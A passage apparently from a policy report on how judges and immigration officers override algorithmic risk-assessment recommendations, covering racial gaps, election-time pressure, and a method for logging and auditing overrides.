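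Among moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. She suggests that a judge may read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Stevenson similarly told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

That finding deserves less confidence than the one about counties. In Albright's 2024 draft, the racial gap that remained after allowing for differences between judges could have been due to chance. Albright now lists the 2019 study among her "resting papers". In a 2018 article, Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention once she allowed for different trends in different regions. A racial gap in the type of bail set needn't lead to one in detention, since many people who faced money bail could pay it.

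The remedy depends on where the gap arises. If whole counties ignore the presumption, making overrides harder everywhere should have the most effect in those counties, because they have the most overrides to stop. If individual judges interpret the same label differently depending on a defendant's race, requiring written reasons might expose the pattern. But a judge can write "flight risk" for one defendant and overlook the same facts in another's file, so a reviewer would need to see the cases where the judge followed the presumption as well as those where she overrode it.

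Allegheny County's experience suggests that a firm default can narrow the racial gap in investigation rates. The county's 2024 review cites researchers who found that, among the highest-risk reports, the difference between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. But De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no significant change in racial disparities in the tool's first 17 months, when a default for high scores already existed.

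### Elections and changes of government

Override rates also vary with politics. In the study of judicial elections described earlier, judges followed detention recommendations more often just before the vote. Anyone looking only at the override rate would have concluded that the judges had come to trust the tool.

Immigration officers don't face voters, but their superiors change when a new president takes office. After the new administration issued instructions in February 2017, New York's officers overrode the tool more often for people with a low danger rating. They became harsher while overriding more, whereas judges became harsher before an election while overriding less, because the tools recommended different things.

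A rule that works in ordinary months may fail when officials are under pressure. Before an election, a judge's expected loss from releasing someone may rise so much that having to write a reason no longer deters her from setting money bail. An agency can check for this by comparing how often judges who are up for re-election and judges who aren't override release recommendations in the same months. If the first group starts overriding them more often, the agency could have a second judge review those overrides until after the election.

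### Auditing overrides

The log should cover every case, because an override means little without the similar cases in which the official followed the recommendation. For each case, it should contain:

- the score, level and recommendation as the official saw them, and the facts that produced them
- the decision, who made it and when, including cases where nobody acted and the default applied
- the reason for any override, and any fact behind it that the score leaves out
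- whether a supervisor reversed the decision or sent back the reason
- whether and when the person left jail, and whether money was the obstacle
- any missed court dates and new arrests, with their dates
- the person's race, sex, age and county, kept where the official can't see them.

Cases without a score belong in the log too, since officials can avoid an override by never running the tool.

The agency should count overrides towards release separately from overrides towards detention, then compare officials who handle similar cases, ideally from the same shifts. It should compare racial groups within each official's cases before combining results across officials. Ranking individual officials is risky. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. If 16% of those released committed misconduct, chance alone could move her misconduct rate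 by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. It is safer to compare groups of officials or use several years of data.

To find out whether a heavier burden would help, the agency can introduce it in some randomly chosen courts and leave the others alone. This yields information that no audit of old files can, because some people who would have stayed in jail now go free. The calculation is

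risk of the newly released = additional people in trouble ÷ additional people released.

In the example at the start of this section, the answer is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, in Court A and 80 ÷ 200, or 40%, in Court B. With 1,000 cases before the change and 1,000 after, chance could move the estimate by about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish Court A from Court B, but not 10% from 20%. Most agencies would need to combine data from several courts.

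The agency should decide what risk it will accept before it sees the result. If the limit is 15% and the newly released people have a risk of 10%, it can extend the burden to more courts. If their risk is 40%, it should withdraw the burden or exempt the kinds of facts that judges were right to worry about. The agency should test overrides towards release separately, by checking whether the people whom officials released against advice did better than their scores predicted. It can do this now because those outcomes are already visible.

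A second test uses the tool's mistakes, as in Allegheny County. Each month the agency recalculates a sample of scores from corrected records and compares how often officials overrode the correct scores and the incorrect ones. If officials override both equally often, they probably aren't catching errors, and the agency should find out whether they lack the information, the time or the willingness to disagree. If the agency discovers a fault that affects many scores, it should immediately suspend the burden on overrides for those cases.

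| Warning sign | What may be happening | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides fall while cases without a score rise | Officials are avoiding the tool | Require a score or an explanation for its absence |
| Officials override wrong scores no more often than right ones | Nobody is checking the facts | Show officials the inputs and make those overrides easier |
| Nearly all overrides go in one direction | Officials fear one kind of mistake, or the cut-off is badly placed | Test the burden separately in each direction |
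| Overrides jump before an election or after a notorious crime | Officials are responding to pressure | Add a second reviewer for a fixed period |
| One official overrides more often for one racial group with similar facts | The official reads the same label differently | Have someone review matched files with race removed |
| Overrides fall after the agency changes the scoring | The tool now recommends what officials already did | Recalculate old cases under both versions |
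| Misconduct rises sharply among the newly released | The burden is stopping well-founded overrides | Loosen it for the reasons that proved accurate |
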